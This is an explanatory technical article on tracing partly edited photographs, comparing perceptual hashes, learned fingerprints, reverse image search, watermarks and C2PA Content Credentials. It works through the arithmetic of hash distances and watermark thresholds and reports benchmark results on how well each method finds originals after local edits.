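# Tracing Partly Edited Photographs with Image Hashes, Reverse Search, Watermarks and Content Credentials

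## Partly edited photographs and four ways of tracing them

Image tracing means finding out where a picture came from and what has happened to it since. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and social platforms rely on four main techniques. Perceptual hashes, and similar fingerprints computed by neural networks, find copies of a picture by its appearance. Reverse image search looks for the picture, or others like it, on the open web. Invisible watermarks are faint signals that software adds to the pixels for a detector to read later. Signed edit histories, usually called Content Credentials, are stored in the file and follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). All four work less well on partial edits, which change one region of a real photograph and leave the rest looking the same.

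A stranger could save a newspaper's published photograph of a mayor walking calmly out of a courthouse between two police officers, change her face so that she is in tears, and post the result. The courthouse, the officers and the light would be unchanged, and the face would fill perhaps 4% of the frame. The altered arrest photograph that the White House posted is a similar real case. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested with 30,000 edited photographs in which the median altered region covered roughly 4% of the picture.

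### Kinds of partial edit

The stranger can add tears to the face in several ways. Splicing means pasting in pixels from a different photograph, such as one of the mayor at a funeral. The courthouse picture is then the host image, the funeral picture is the donor image, and combining them is called compositing. Copy-move takes the pixels from elsewhere in the same picture. It cannot supply tears, but it can clone an officer or hide one under a patch of courthouse wall. *GDD* (2026), a dataset of doctored remote-sensing images, distinguishes splicing from copy-move by whether the source and target are the same image. *GIFTBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that locate forgeries, classifies both relocated and painted-over objects as copy-move and extends splicing to include swapped backgrounds.

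Removal deletes something and leaves a hole, which is usually filled by inpainting. Inpainting software generates new content for a selected region to match its surroundings. Older inpainting spreads the neighbouring colours inward, which is enough to remove a lamp post against the sky. Generative inpainting also takes a written instruction, so it can add things as easily as remove them, and "the woman is crying" would be enough to make the mayor appear to cry. Recolouring changes the hue of a region but keeps its shapes. Changing the text on a sign or banner may alter very few pixels but reverse the picture's meaning.

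These labels mix technique with outcome, and researchers group edits differently. *EditSleuth* (2026) sorts them into twelve categories, mostly by outcome, including text edits, background changes and a "human-centric" class for changes of pose, expression or clothing that keep the person's identity. The mayor's tears belong in that class whatever technique the stranger used. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) sorts edits by technique. The researchers altered a blob covering 1, 3, 10 or 25% of a photograph in one of six ways: a splice, a copy-move, classical inpainting, learned inpainting, a hue rotation, or a flat label with new text. All six leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas the stranger's edit may have altered more than the mayor's face.

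### When an editor redraws the whole picture

Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, distinguish spliced edits, which change only the pixels in the selected region, from fully regenerated ones, in which the model re-renders the whole picture. In one of their examples, the user selects a region and types "skis". The skis appear, but the teeth, sunglasses and beard elsewhere in the photograph also change slightly.

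Nebioglu and colleagues explain why. Many inpainting tools are latent diffusion models, which do their work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the photograph $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the generator fills in the part of the grid under the mask $M$ (the selected region), and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the whole grid back into pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{D}(\text{ReverseDiffusion}(\mathcal{E}(x), M)).$$

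Every pixel of $\tilde{x}$ comes out of the decoder, including those the edit was not meant to change. The grid keeps little random fine detail such as sensor noise, so the picture returns with the same content but less grain. Sometimes the damage is visible. In one example, the mask covers a nose, but the area around an eye is distorted. The team also ran real photographs through the encoder and decoder without editing them. This alone reproduced 97.3% of the shift they had measured in the background's frequency content, and the generator contributed 1.6%.

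Software can undo most of this by pasting the original pixels back outside the mask,

$$x' = M\tilde{x} + (1-M)\,x,$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the selected region and 0 elsewhere. Photoshop's generative tool does so and softens the border. It doesn't always work. Mareen and colleagues gave up on spliced versions for the open model Stable Diffusion XL because it discoloured the entire picture, and the pasted region stood out.

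Editors that work from an instruction are even less predictable. According to *Image generation*, OpenAI's documentation for its current image models, the model uses a mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) gave two editors the same small jobs, such as painting "TURN 5" on asphalt or turning a jacket charcoal grey, and one of them, Qwen-Image-Edit, redrew the scene for a few prompts. Versions of the same editor also differ. *Depth Estimators Are Implicit Neural Fields for 3D Scene Geometry Inpainting* (2026) compared how editors fill marked gaps in pictures of scenes. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 shifted the colours of the whole picture and Google's Nano Banana pushed it out of alignment, while the newer Nano Banana 2 kept to the gap much better. *SR-Edit* (2026) lists a person's identity among the things that can change unintentionally outside the edited region,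 so the two officers in the courthouse photograph could come back as subtly different men.

When software redraws a whole picture to change one part, a viewer would still call the result a partial edit, but forensic programs are much worse at locating the change. Mareen and colleagues tested programs that try to mark the altered pixels and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program marks most of the altered pixels and few others. CAT-Net, the best of them on spliced pictures, averaged 0.89 on those and 0.02 on fully regenerated ones, while TruFor fell from 0.75 to 0.14. Such programs depend on a mismatch between the traces inside the edited region and those outside it, and a complete redraw leaves the same traces everywhere.

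### What each method stores or adds

A perceptual hash is a short code that software computes from a picture's appearance, designed so that compression or resizing changes few of its bits. Meta's PDQ hash has 256 bits. A learned fingerprint serves the same purpose but is a longer list of numbers computed by a neural network. A platform or an archive computes the codes in advance for every picture it wants to recognise and keeps them in a registry. This doesn't alter the pictures, so it works for photographs that are decades old. To check the picture of the crying mayor, the software computes its code, finds the nearest one in the registry, and declares a match if the two are close enough. Two hashes are close enough if their Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ, is within a cut-off called the match threshold.

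Reverse image search does not require the newspaper to register anything, because a search company has already crawled the web and indexed the pictures it found, along with the pages around them. The checker, usually a person, uploads the suspect picture and gets back similar pictures with links. A person then has to open the older result, compare the faces, and read the date and caption. This works only if the engine has crawled a page that shows the calm version.

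An invisible watermark has to be in the picture before it goes out. It may come from a photo agency or from the software that generated or edited the image. A detector later reads back the payload, a string of bits that can serve as the key to a registry entry. Traditional watermarks spread over the whole picture. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer designs. Local watermarks sit in one region or object, and their detector also locates them. Tamper-locating watermarks aim to show which part of a protected picture someone has since altered.

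A C2PA manifest is a record signed by the camera or editing program with a private key. It contains statements about the picture, such as "created" or "edited", and a cryptographic hash of the file's contents. This hash is called the hard binding, and it no longer matches if the bound contents change. In the news workflow that C2PA describes, the photojournalist's camera, the editing program and the newspaper's publishing system all support these records, and a composite can list its source pictures as ingredients. The checker's software verifies the signature, looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers and recomputes the hash. It does not assess the scene itself, and a C2PA white paper (2025) states that the credentials do not show whether the recorded history is true. Since anyone can strip a manifest from a file, the standard also allows a soft binding, which is a watermark or fingerprint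 that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest.

### Two questions and four errors

Someone who holds the crying picture may want to know which photograph it came from and whether anyone has changed it. A method may work well for one question and badly for the other, partly by design. A perceptual hash has to match despite small differences, or it would miss every recompressed copy, and a new face on 4% of the frame may count as a small difference. A hard binding breaks after any change, and Kazempourradi and colleagues note that re-encoding, resizing or a screenshot strips or invalidates a manifest, so a broken binding doesn't show whether someone added fake tears or only uploaded the picture.

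A search for the original can miss a copy, returning nothing even though the calm photograph is in the registry or on the web. It can also return the wrong source, which on the courthouse steps is most likely to be a frame taken by a photographer standing a metre to the left. General-purpose fingerprints are prone to this error because they capture what a picture shows more than which picture it is. A splice has more than one source, so a search that returns only the funeral photograph has found where the face came from but missed the rest.

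The number of false matches also grows with the size of the registry. If an unrelated pair of pictures passes the threshold with probability $p$ and the registry holds $N$ pictures, each query from outside the registry returns $Np$ false matches on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues set $p$ at one in ten million for their main results. With the 98,985 references in their registry, that gives about one false match per hundred such queries; with ten million references, it would give one per query. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more copies.

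When checking whether a photograph has been changed, one error is to accept an altered copy as the original. This often results from a correct match. The hash leads to the newspaper's photograph, the screen shows the newspaper's name and caption, and the viewer assumes that the added tears were in the original too. The lookup worked correctly, but the viewer mistook a copy derived from the photograph for the photograph itself.

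The opposite error is to label a real photograph as AI-made. Nebioglu and colleagues deliberately caused this error in detectors that judge pictures from pixel traces alone, a technique separate from the four above. When they passed real photographs through an image generator's encoder and decoder, one detector labelled 91% of them fake. The content of the edited region hardly mattered, since replacing all the generated pixels with real content changed the rate by about one percentage point. They also tested pictures that kept the generated region but had the original pixels restored everywhere else. The commercial detector Hive caught 83% of the ordinary inpainted pictures but 10% of these. The same shortcut therefore causes both errors, depending on whether a photograph's background went through the generator.

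### The original's mark and the editing tool's mark

The newspaper may have added a watermark or manifest to the calm photograph before publishing it, or the stranger's software may have added one to the crying version when saving it. Finding a watermark means nearly opposite things in the two cases.

Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) describes a mark left by the editing tool. Since February 2025, Google Photos has added an invisible watermark, SynthID, to pictures that users change with a generative feature called Reimagine. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a generative tool handled the picture, but it doesn't help find the original photograph. Its absence means little, because another editor may add no mark, and Google warns that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may be too small to label. Other Google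 tools leave a note in the file's metadata, which Google Photos displays as "Edited using Generative AI" (9to5Google, 2025). That note is accurate for the mayor's tears, but it is equally accurate for a photograph from which someone has erased a speck of dust, and a reader who takes it to mean "AI-made" would be mislabelling a real photograph.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act encourages marks of this kind by requiring the makers of generative systems to ensure that outputs are detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty falls on the makers of the tools, so it does not put a mark on the newspaper's calm photograph.

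The newspaper's own watermark, by contrast, leads back to the original if it survives the edit, but by itself it gives no information about the face. Only a watermark that also locates damage can show whether the face was edited. OmniGuard, one of the systems that Yao and colleagues tested, therefore embeds two signals. The first is a copyright payload meant to survive local edits. Such edits corrupt the second, and the damage shows where they were made.

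If the stranger uses an editor that redraws the whole picture and adds its own watermark, the redraw may wipe out the newspaper's mark, even far from the face. The checker then learns that AI was involved but loses the trail to the calm photograph. If the stranger instead pastes in the tears with a tool that adds no watermark, the newspaper's mark may well survive in the other 96% of the frame. A checker who looks no further will then wrongly attribute the edited face to the newspaper.

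## What the designs predict for a local change

Hashes and watermarks are simple enough that arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how much an edit to one region should disturb them. For a perceptual hash, the arithmetic estimates how many bits should flip, which can be compared with the match threshold. For a watermark, it estimates what share of the payload an edit can scramble before the detector stops reporting a match.

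### The average hash

*Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) describes the simplest design, the average hash (aHash). The software shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey cells and compares each cell with the mean of all 64. A brighter cell becomes a 1 and a darker one a 0, so each bit corresponds to one place in the picture.

If the mayor's face lies inside a block of two by two cells, editing it changes at most four cells, so it directly flips at most four bits. The edit can also flip bits elsewhere by moving the mean. If all four cells become 40 grey levels darker, on a scale of 0 to 255, the mean drops by 4 × 40 / 64 = 2.5 levels. The bit for any other cell that was less than 2.5 levels below the old mean then changes from 0 to 1. If the cells have a standard deviation of 50 levels, that happens to about one of them.

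A forty-level change is drastic, closer to covering the head with a black bag than to adding tears. Tears barely move a cell's average, and a bit flips only when that average crosses the mean, so the most likely distance between the hashes of the calm and crying pictures is zero. Shifting the face relative to the grid doesn't change this much. A square face covering 4% of the frame is 1.6 cells wide and can touch as many as nine cells, but the cells it barely overlaps hardly change.

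Each bit of the difference hash, dHash, records whether a cell is brighter than its neighbour in the same row, rather than brighter than the mean. Editing a two-by-two block affects three comparisons in each of two rows, so it can flip at most six bits.

### PDQ, step by step

No bit in a hash from Meta's PDQ corresponds to a single place in the image. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes the algorithm's steps, and *pdq_hasher.go*, a Go implementation, contains the exact arithmetic.

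PDQ first discards colour by replacing each pixel with its luminance, $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$. If the mayor wears a red scarf with RGB values (200, 0, 0) and the stranger recolours it green (0, 102, 0), the luminance stays at about 60 and the hash does not change.

Next, the program blurs the picture and reduces it to 64 by 64 cells. In a photograph 1,024 pixels square, each cell represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels. New lettering on a small sign mostly averages out, but the mayor's face, at 4% of the frame, still covers about 164 of the 4,096 cells.

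The program then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns that each run across the whole picture. PDQ keeps the 16 slowest patterns in each direction, apart from the constant one, which gives 256 numbers called coefficients. If $A_{xy}$ is the brightness of a cell, the coefficient for pattern $(u,v)$ is

$$B_{uv}=\sum_{x=0}^{63}\sum_{y=0}^{63} D_{ux}\,A_{xy}\,D_{vy},\qquad D_{ux}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{64}}\,\cos\frac{\pi u(2x+1)}{128},$$

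with $u$ and $v$ running from 1 to 16. Now let an edit change the cells in a region $R$ by amounts $\delta_{xy}$. Because the formula is a plain sum, each coefficient moves by

$$\Delta B_{uv}=\sum_{(x,y)\in R} D_{ux}\,\delta_{xy}\,D_{vy}.$$

None of the cosines is zero for these values of $u$ and $x$, so changing a single cell changes all 256 coefficients, each by at most $\delta/32$.

Finally, the program finds the median of the 256 coefficients and writes a 1 for each coefficient above it and a 0 for the rest. Small changes therefore flip only the bits of coefficients that were already close to the median. Barring ties, half the bits are 1s, so whenever one bit turns on, another must turn off, and the distance between two PDQ hashes is always even.

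Two PDQ hashes normally count as a match if they differ by 31 bits or fewer. *PDQ* (2026), the documentation of a Go package, repeats this recommendation from Meta, along with a warning to discard hashes of nearly featureless pictures. Meta's design paper, as quoted by another package, *gopdq* (2026), leaves the distance to the system's designer and reports good results on evaluation data at 30, 20 or less. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026), an explainer for the cooperative Hypha, gives distances for one example picture. Heavy JPEG compression changed 2 bits of its PDQ hash, shrinking the picture changed 10, adding noise changed 14, and cropping it by 10 pixels changed 18. The hash of a different picture was 120 bits away.

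How far should a partial edit move the hash? A rough estimate is possible for the case where a share $a$ of the frame is unrelated new content with the same contrast as the old. Treat each coefficient as a random number from a bell curve, with every part of the frame contributing equally to its variance. The old and new values then have a correlation of $1-a$, and the probability that they fall on opposite sides of the median is $\arccos(1-a)/\pi$. The expected distance is

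$$d \approx \frac{256}{\pi}\arccos(1-a).$$

This gives about 12 bits for an edit covering 1% of the frame, 23 bits for 4%, 37 for 10% and 59 for 25%. The estimate passes 31 bits when the edit covers about 7% of the frame. Contrast is uneven in real photographs, so that percentage will vary a good deal between pictures.

The crying face should change far fewer than 23 bits, because it has the same outline, hair and light as the original face. PDQ should therefore easily match the crying picture to the newspaper's photograph. A stranger who wanted to avoid a match would have to cover about a tenth of the frame with something quite different.

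Redrawing the whole picture should also make little difference, because it mainly alters fine grain, which PDQ averages away at the start. An editor that also shifts the picture out of alignment is probably more of a problem, since a 10-pixel crop changed 18 bits in Cole's example.

### McKeown's example

McKeown's conference slides include a small test of this kind. He took a picture of astronauts and compared its hashes with those of a compressed copy and a slightly edited copy. He did the same for two different pictures. He reported normalized distances, the share of bits that differ. The bit counts below are those distances multiplied by the length of each hash. The pHash in the table is the older design that PDQ resembles. It applies the cosine transform to a 32 by 32 grid and keeps 64 coefficients.

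| Hash | Length in bits | Compressed copy | Edited copy | Different pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 64 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| dHash | 64 | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| pHash | 64 | 0 | 6 | 40 |

The distances fall in the order the designs predict. The edit changed aHash least, flipping one of the roughly four bits it could have flipped, and pHash most, because the cosine transform spreads the change over the entire code. pHash changed by six bits, which matches the rough formula for a 64-bit hash and a 4% patch, though one picture is not enough to test the formula. All three distances are far below those between different pictures, so a lookup with any sensible threshold would find the original astronauts picture.

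McKeown also tested on a larger scale where a local change shows up in the code. He pasted the same image into the top-left corner of 20,000 photographs and measured which bits stopped helping to tell the photographs apart. In aHash, these bits formed a block at the top left. In pHash, they formed crossing rows and columns throughout the code. In Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, the pattern resembled noise. We can't calculate in advance how many bits a partial edit will change in a learned hash like this, so only experiments can show how it responds.

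The position of a flipped bit in aHash indicates roughly where the picture changed. The Hamming distance loses that information because it only counts the flipped bits. McKeown tried distance measures that give extra weight to clusters of changed bits, with mixed results, but these give no extra weight to an edit that flips only one bit.

A strict threshold may not reliably expose edits, even though McKeown's compressed copy scored 0 and his edited copy did not. Under PDQ, adding noise or cropping a few pixels changes 14 to 18 bits of the hash, and a new expression on a small face may well change fewer.

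### How many watermark bits an edit can scramble

Detectors usually read a payload with some errors. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe a test for a checker who already knows which payload to expect. The checker accepts the watermark if at least $k$ of its $n$ bits agree with that payload. An unmarked picture also yields bits when a detector processes it. If those bits behave like tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a false match is

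$$P(k,n)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,2^{-n}.$$

The researchers chose the smallest $k$ that keeps this probability at or below one in a million. With a 32-bit payload, as in the Watermark Anything Model, 529 of the $2^{32}$ possible outcomes have at most two wrong bits (496 with two, 32 with one and one with none). That is a probability of about 1.2 in ten million, so $k$ can be 30. Allowing a third wrong bit adds 4,960 outcomes and pushes the probability above the limit. The same rule requires 74 of 100 bits to match for TrustMark and 167 of 256 for PixelSeal. A 16-bit payload can't satisfy it, since even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

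A toy model shows what these thresholds mean for an edit. Assume that the edit reduces a share $f$ of the bits to pure chance and leaves the others intact. Half of the scrambled bits will still agree by luck, so the expected agreement is $1-f/2$. Setting this equal to $k/n$ gives the largest share that the test tolerates on average,

$$f = 2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right),$$

which is about 0.70 for the 256-bit payload, 0.52 for the 100-bit payload and 0.13 for the 32-bit payload. The long payload is so tolerant because 256 coin tosses rarely stray far from half heads, so a modest surplus of agreement is already convincing. With 32 tosses, luck plays a bigger part and the test has to be stricter.

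If an edit to 4% of the frame scrambled 4% of the bits, the expected agreement would be 98% and all three watermarks would pass.

That calculation assumes that the checker already has a candidate payload, perhaps from a hash lookup that found the newspaper's photograph. Someone who has only the crying picture must read the payload from scratch, which is harder. TrustMark uses part of its 100 bits for error correction and can repair five wrong bits in the mode that Kazempourradi and colleagues used. In the toy model an edit causes $100f/2$ errors on average, so exact reading starts to fail at an $f$ of about 0.10, far below 0.52. PixelSeal has no error correction. If an edit scrambles 4% of its 256 bits, or about ten, the probability that all ten come out right by luck is about one in a thousand.

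### Where real watermarks depart from the toy model

The toy model gives each bit its own patch of the picture. Many watermarks instead spread every bit over the whole frame, so an edit weakens all of them a little. If each bit's signal is three times as strong as the noise and the edit removes 4% of that signal, the error rate per bit rises from about 0.13% to 0.20%, which is milder than the toy model's result. According to *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026), the drawback of spreading the signal is that partial damage or a slight misalignment can disrupt the whole decoder at once.

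When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to a quarter of their area, the misalignment reduced TrustMark's agreement to chance, about 50%, whereas the toy model would give 62.5%. Replacing a face leaves the rest of the frame in place, but someone who edits a picture may well crop it before posting.

The more serious departure is that $f$ may be unrelated to the size of the edit. When a tool redraws the whole picture, $f$ may be close to 1 even for an edit that covers 4% of the frame. Yao and colleagues found that the evidence for one local watermark stayed strong after a splice but dropped almost to zero after inpainting, even when the inpainted region was well away from the mark. Diffusion editing also involves randomness, so according to *Editing Away the Evidence*, the same watermarked picture can keep more or less of its mark from one run to the next.

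Treating bits as fair coin tosses is also an assumption, though a better one for watermarks than for hashes. Across 85 unmarked pictures, the number of PixelSeal bits that agreed with an arbitrary payload followed the coin-toss curve closely and never exceeded 158, below the 167 needed for a match. Finding no false matches in so few pictures is compatible with a true rate as high as 4%, so the figure of one in a million depends on the formula. The false-match rate also depends on the test. TrustMark's built-in detector accepts any valid payload, not just the expected one, and TrustMark's four variants reported a watermark on 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked pictures.

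### Registry arithmetic

If a registry holds $N$ pictures and each comparison has a false-match probability of $p$, an unregistered query produces $Np$ false matches on average. The probability of at least one false match is no higher than $Np$, even if the comparisons are not independent. With ten million pictures, a $p$ of one in a billion therefore keeps that probability at or below $10^7 \times 10^{-9} = 0.01$, or 1%.

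Even a 1% false-match rate may be too high. Suppose a platform checks a million uploads, and 1,000 of them derive from registered photographs. About 10,000 of the others would get a wrong match, compared with at most 1,000 correct matches, so more than nine in ten matches would attach the wrong newspaper's name to a picture.

The arithmetic applies to watermarks whenever a checker has no expected payload and compares the bits with every payload in the registry. With a false-match limit of one in a million per comparison, ten million payloads could give up to ten false matches per picture. The table shows the result of tightening the limit to one in a billion, using the same formula and toy model.

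| Payload length | Bits needed, limit of one in a million | Tolerated share $f$ | Bits needed, limit of one in a billion | Tolerated share $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 167 | 0.70 | 176 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 74 | 0.52 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 30 | 0.13 | 32 | 0 |

The larger registry barely affects the 256-bit payload, but it leaves a 32-bit payload with no tolerance for bit errors. A 4% edit scrambles about one of the 32 bits, and that bit has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the lookup for the crying mayor image would fail about half the time.

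For hashes and fingerprints, even measuring a rate of one in a billion is hard. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran 27,684 calibration queries against 98,985 references, or about 2.7 billion comparisons. They reported only rates that implied at least five false pairs in the calibration data, and one in a billion implies fewer than three. The lowest rate they reported was one in a hundred million. A service with ten million photographs would have to rely on a $p$ that nobody had measured directly or run a larger calibration of its own.

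The coin-toss formula is unreliable here because it underestimates how often unrelated pictures have very similar hashes. It gives two unrelated 256-bit hashes a probability of around $10^{-37}$ of being 31 bits or fewer apart, which would make false matches impossible in practice. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, found that PDQ distances between unrelated pictures had almost exactly the average and spread that coin tosses would give, but the closest pairs were closer than coin tosses would predict. Among recompressed pictures from a set of a million, the closest unrelated pair was 64 bits apart. Coin tosses would bring a given pair that close about twice in $10^{16}$ tries.

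Shorter hashes do worse. *MONET* (2026), which describes removing duplicates from a large collection of pictures for training image generators, reports unrelated pictures whose 64-bit pHash codes differed by a single bit. If the bits were random, that would happen about three times in $10^{18}$ comparisons. The confused pictures shared a layout, such as horizontal stripes, a small object like a bee or a coffee mug on a plain background, or a product centred on white.

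The average $p$ can therefore be a poor guide to a newspaper's own archive. Photographs of a lone speaker at a lectern in front of a plain curtain have much the same layout, and a 64-bit hash may confuse them far more often than average. The courthouse picture has three figures and a good deal of stonework, so the hash should confuse it with others less often, except with other photographs of the same moment.

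## Laboratory tests of hashes and learned fingerprints

By arithmetic, PDQ should still match a photograph after a small edit, but a neural network's response can't be predicted this way. Kazempourradi and colleagues gave both kinds of method the same test in their October 2026 benchmark. They edited registered photographs in known places, checked whether each method could still find the original, and then whether software could mark the altered region.

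### Six thousand edited pictures

The researchers took 500 photographs from Amazon Berkeley Objects, a public collection of product pictures, and made twelve altered versions of each. Software made one local edit in each version, inside a smooth blob that covered 1, 3, 10 or 25% of the frame and sat where the picture had some texture. The six types of edit ranged from a splice to a flat label with new text.

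Some of the edited pictures were not processed further. The rest went through JPEG compression at quality 75, shrinking and compression, or a 90% crop, to imitate what happens to pictures online. The design was balanced, so each treatment and each blob size should account for about 1,500 pictures. The team then looked up all 6,000 in a registry of 98,985 photographs that included the originals.

These blobs are a crude substitute for the mayor's tears, since nobody chose them to change what a picture means. A kettle on a white background also has much less detail across the frame than a courthouse. The experiment doesn't cover editors that redraw the whole picture.

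All three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, a company that develops provenance software. They state that the company built none of the methods in the benchmark and has no commercial ties to the people who built them. They have published their scripts and the result of every query.

### How SSCD and DINOv2 learn

The partial-edit results cover two perceptual hashes, PDQ and the Image-Code of the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which is an ISO standard. They also cover two neural networks, SSCD and DINOv2. The Image-Code software trims any uniform border, shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey cells, applies a cosine transform as PDQ does, and keeps 64 bits. The networks have no such fixed procedure, and how they measure similarity depends on their training.

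SSCD is a copy detector. Kazempourradi and colleagues summarise its training as self-supervised contrastive learning with heavy augmentation. In practice, software takes a photograph and makes two altered copies of it, for example by cropping, blurring and recolouring. It passes both through the network together with altered copies of many other photographs. The network turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, scaled so that the similarity $s$ between two lists runs from −1 to 1. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph, training reduces the quantity

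$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over every other picture in the batch and $\tau$ is a small constant. This is low only if the two copies resemble each other far more than either resembles anything else in the batch. Nobody has to label the photographs, because the software made the copies and knows which belong together.

SSCD's training also includes a term for entropy regularisation, which penalises crowding:

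$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\min_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert .$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of numbers for picture $i$, $n$ is the number of pictures in the batch, and $j$ ranges over the pictures that are not copies of $i$. The penalty grows as $z_i$ gets closer to the nearest $z_j$, so training spreads unrelated pictures apart. That makes it easier to use one match threshold for every kind of picture.

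DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. The training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same photograph. Training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The student also learns to reproduce the teacher's output for patches of the picture that are hidden from it.

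This training rewards recognising the same content in different crops but does little to teach the network to tell apart photographs of two similar courthouses. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how often this leads to a wrong match, using 1,000 other photographs of registered products. DINOv2-S, the smaller version of DINOv2, wrongly matched almost none of them to the registered photograph, while SSCD wrongly matched 0.7%, the highest rate of any method. However, the threshold was fairly strict, and two shots of a chair from different angles differ more than two frames taken a second apart on the courthouse steps.

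### Which methods still found the original

SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of the 6,000 edited pictures, DINOv2-S for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and ISCC for 50.2%.

PDQ's score looks low, since its hash should tolerate unrelated new content over about 7% of the frame, and ranking first is easier than passing a threshold of 31 bits. Cropping probably explains much of the shortfall. In a separate test of changes to whole pictures, when a crop kept 70% of each side, PDQ ranked none of the originals first, while SSCD ranked 98% of them first and DINOv2-S 91%. If PDQ had missed every cropped picture in the partial-edit test and found all the others, it would have scored 75%. This explanation is only a guess, because the researchers don't break the scores down by processing step and the 90% crop in the partial-edit test is milder.

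The largest blobs may also account for some of the misses. Most of the contrast in a product photograph is in the product, so a blob covering a quarter of the frame could hide half the object and change the hash more than it would in a busy street scene.

Kazempourradi and colleagues found that changes too faint to see could push an image's ISCC code past the match threshold, and they attribute this to the step that trims borders. On a white background, a slight disturbance near the edge changes how much border the software removes, which shifts everything inside the 32 by 32 grid. An edit near the margin could plausibly do the same. Few news photographs have a uniform border, so ISCC might do better on the courthouse picture than on pictures of kettles.

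The researchers also tested the methods on photographs from DISC21, a dataset built for copy-detection research. They rated each method by micro-average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when correct matches score higher than wrong ones across all queries.

| Method | Product photographs | DISC21 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DINOv2-S | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| PDQ | 0.52 | 0.30 |
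| ISCC, 64 bits | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The methods rank in the same order on both sets, which is some evidence that the order would hold for news pictures. The gaps between their scores are not a reliable guide, because SSCD's developers trained it on DISC21 data. The tests used whole-picture changes and pasted-in pictures, so they don't show how well the methods would match partly edited ordinary photographs.

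SSCD's training data is licensed only for non-commercial research, which would be a legal obstacle for a service that wanted to use SSCD. Of the methods a company could freely deploy, the DINOv2 networks found the most altered copies.

### Why a top-ranked original can still fail the threshold

Every lookup returns a nearest neighbour, even for a photograph that nobody registered. A service therefore needs a match threshold, or it would attach a wrong source to every such photograph.

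Kazempourradi and colleagues set their threshold using pictures that were not in the registry. They altered these pictures in the same ways as the registered ones, looked up each version, and chose a threshold that only 1% of the versions' best scores passed. SSCD's score passed this threshold for 99% of the registered pictures with a 1% edit, but for only 33% of those with a 25% edit.

Suppose a photograph of a kettle with a large patch painted over scores 0.60 against its original and 0.45 against the most similar photograph of another kettle. The original ranks first by a wide margin, but a service with a threshold of 0.65 reports no match. An edit lowers the score against the original, and the ranking changes only if that score falls below the score of some other picture in the registry. The threshold is fixed, and its level depends on how high the most similar unrelated pictures score.

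Different products in a catalogue can have nearly identical pictures. For example, sellers print the same artwork on cases for different phones and photograph the same ring with different stones. The researchers removed 6,015 such near-copies from the registry before the main tests. When they left them in and counted them as separate products, SSCD's detection rate over all the whole-picture changes fell from 72.5% to 23.6% at the 1% threshold, and DINOv2-S's fell from 62.5% to 19.4%. Keeping or removing the near-copies affected the calibrated results far more than the choice of method did.

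A newspaper's archive has a similar problem. A photographer may file ten nearly identical frames of the mayor coming down the steps. If each frame is a separate entry, the threshold has to be strict enough to tell them apart, and heavily edited copies will then fail to match. If the archive treats the ten frames as one entry, a looser threshold will do, but the lookup will no longer identify the exact frame. The 33% figure therefore applies to one catalogue cleaned in one way, and there is little reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere.

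The researchers also tried a second check on copies with whole-picture changes. Their software looked for distinctive points in the query and in the top-ranked registered picture, and accepted the match only if enough points lined up. Requiring 12 points to line up cut DINOv2-S's wrong matches from 180 to 104 in 26,820 lookups of unregistered pictures, and detection dropped by less than one percentage point. But the check didn't raise detection when the researchers held wrong matches at the level DINOv2-S reached alone. Most of the remaining wrong matches were near-copies, whose points line up just as well.

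The drop from 99% to 33% doesn't make the score a reliable test for tampering either, because a crop or rotation also lowers it and nearly all the pictures with small edits stayed above the threshold. The mayor's tears change about 4% of the frame and leave her features in place, so SSCD would most likely report a confident match.

### Marking the edit once the original is found

A confident match is still useful because software can compare the suspect picture with the registered one. Kazempourradi and colleagues made this comparison in three steps.

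1. The software aligned the edited picture with the original. One version used SIFT, which finds distinctive points in each picture, and RANSAC, which tries many possible alignments and keeps the one that most of the points support. The other used DISK and LightGlue, two neural networks that do similar work.
2. It compared the aligned pictures to produce a map of differences. The team tried a blurred pixel-by-pixel subtraction, two standard measures of visual similarity (SSIM and LPIPS), DINOv2 features of small patches, PDQ hashes of 64 tiles, and a fusion of all five.
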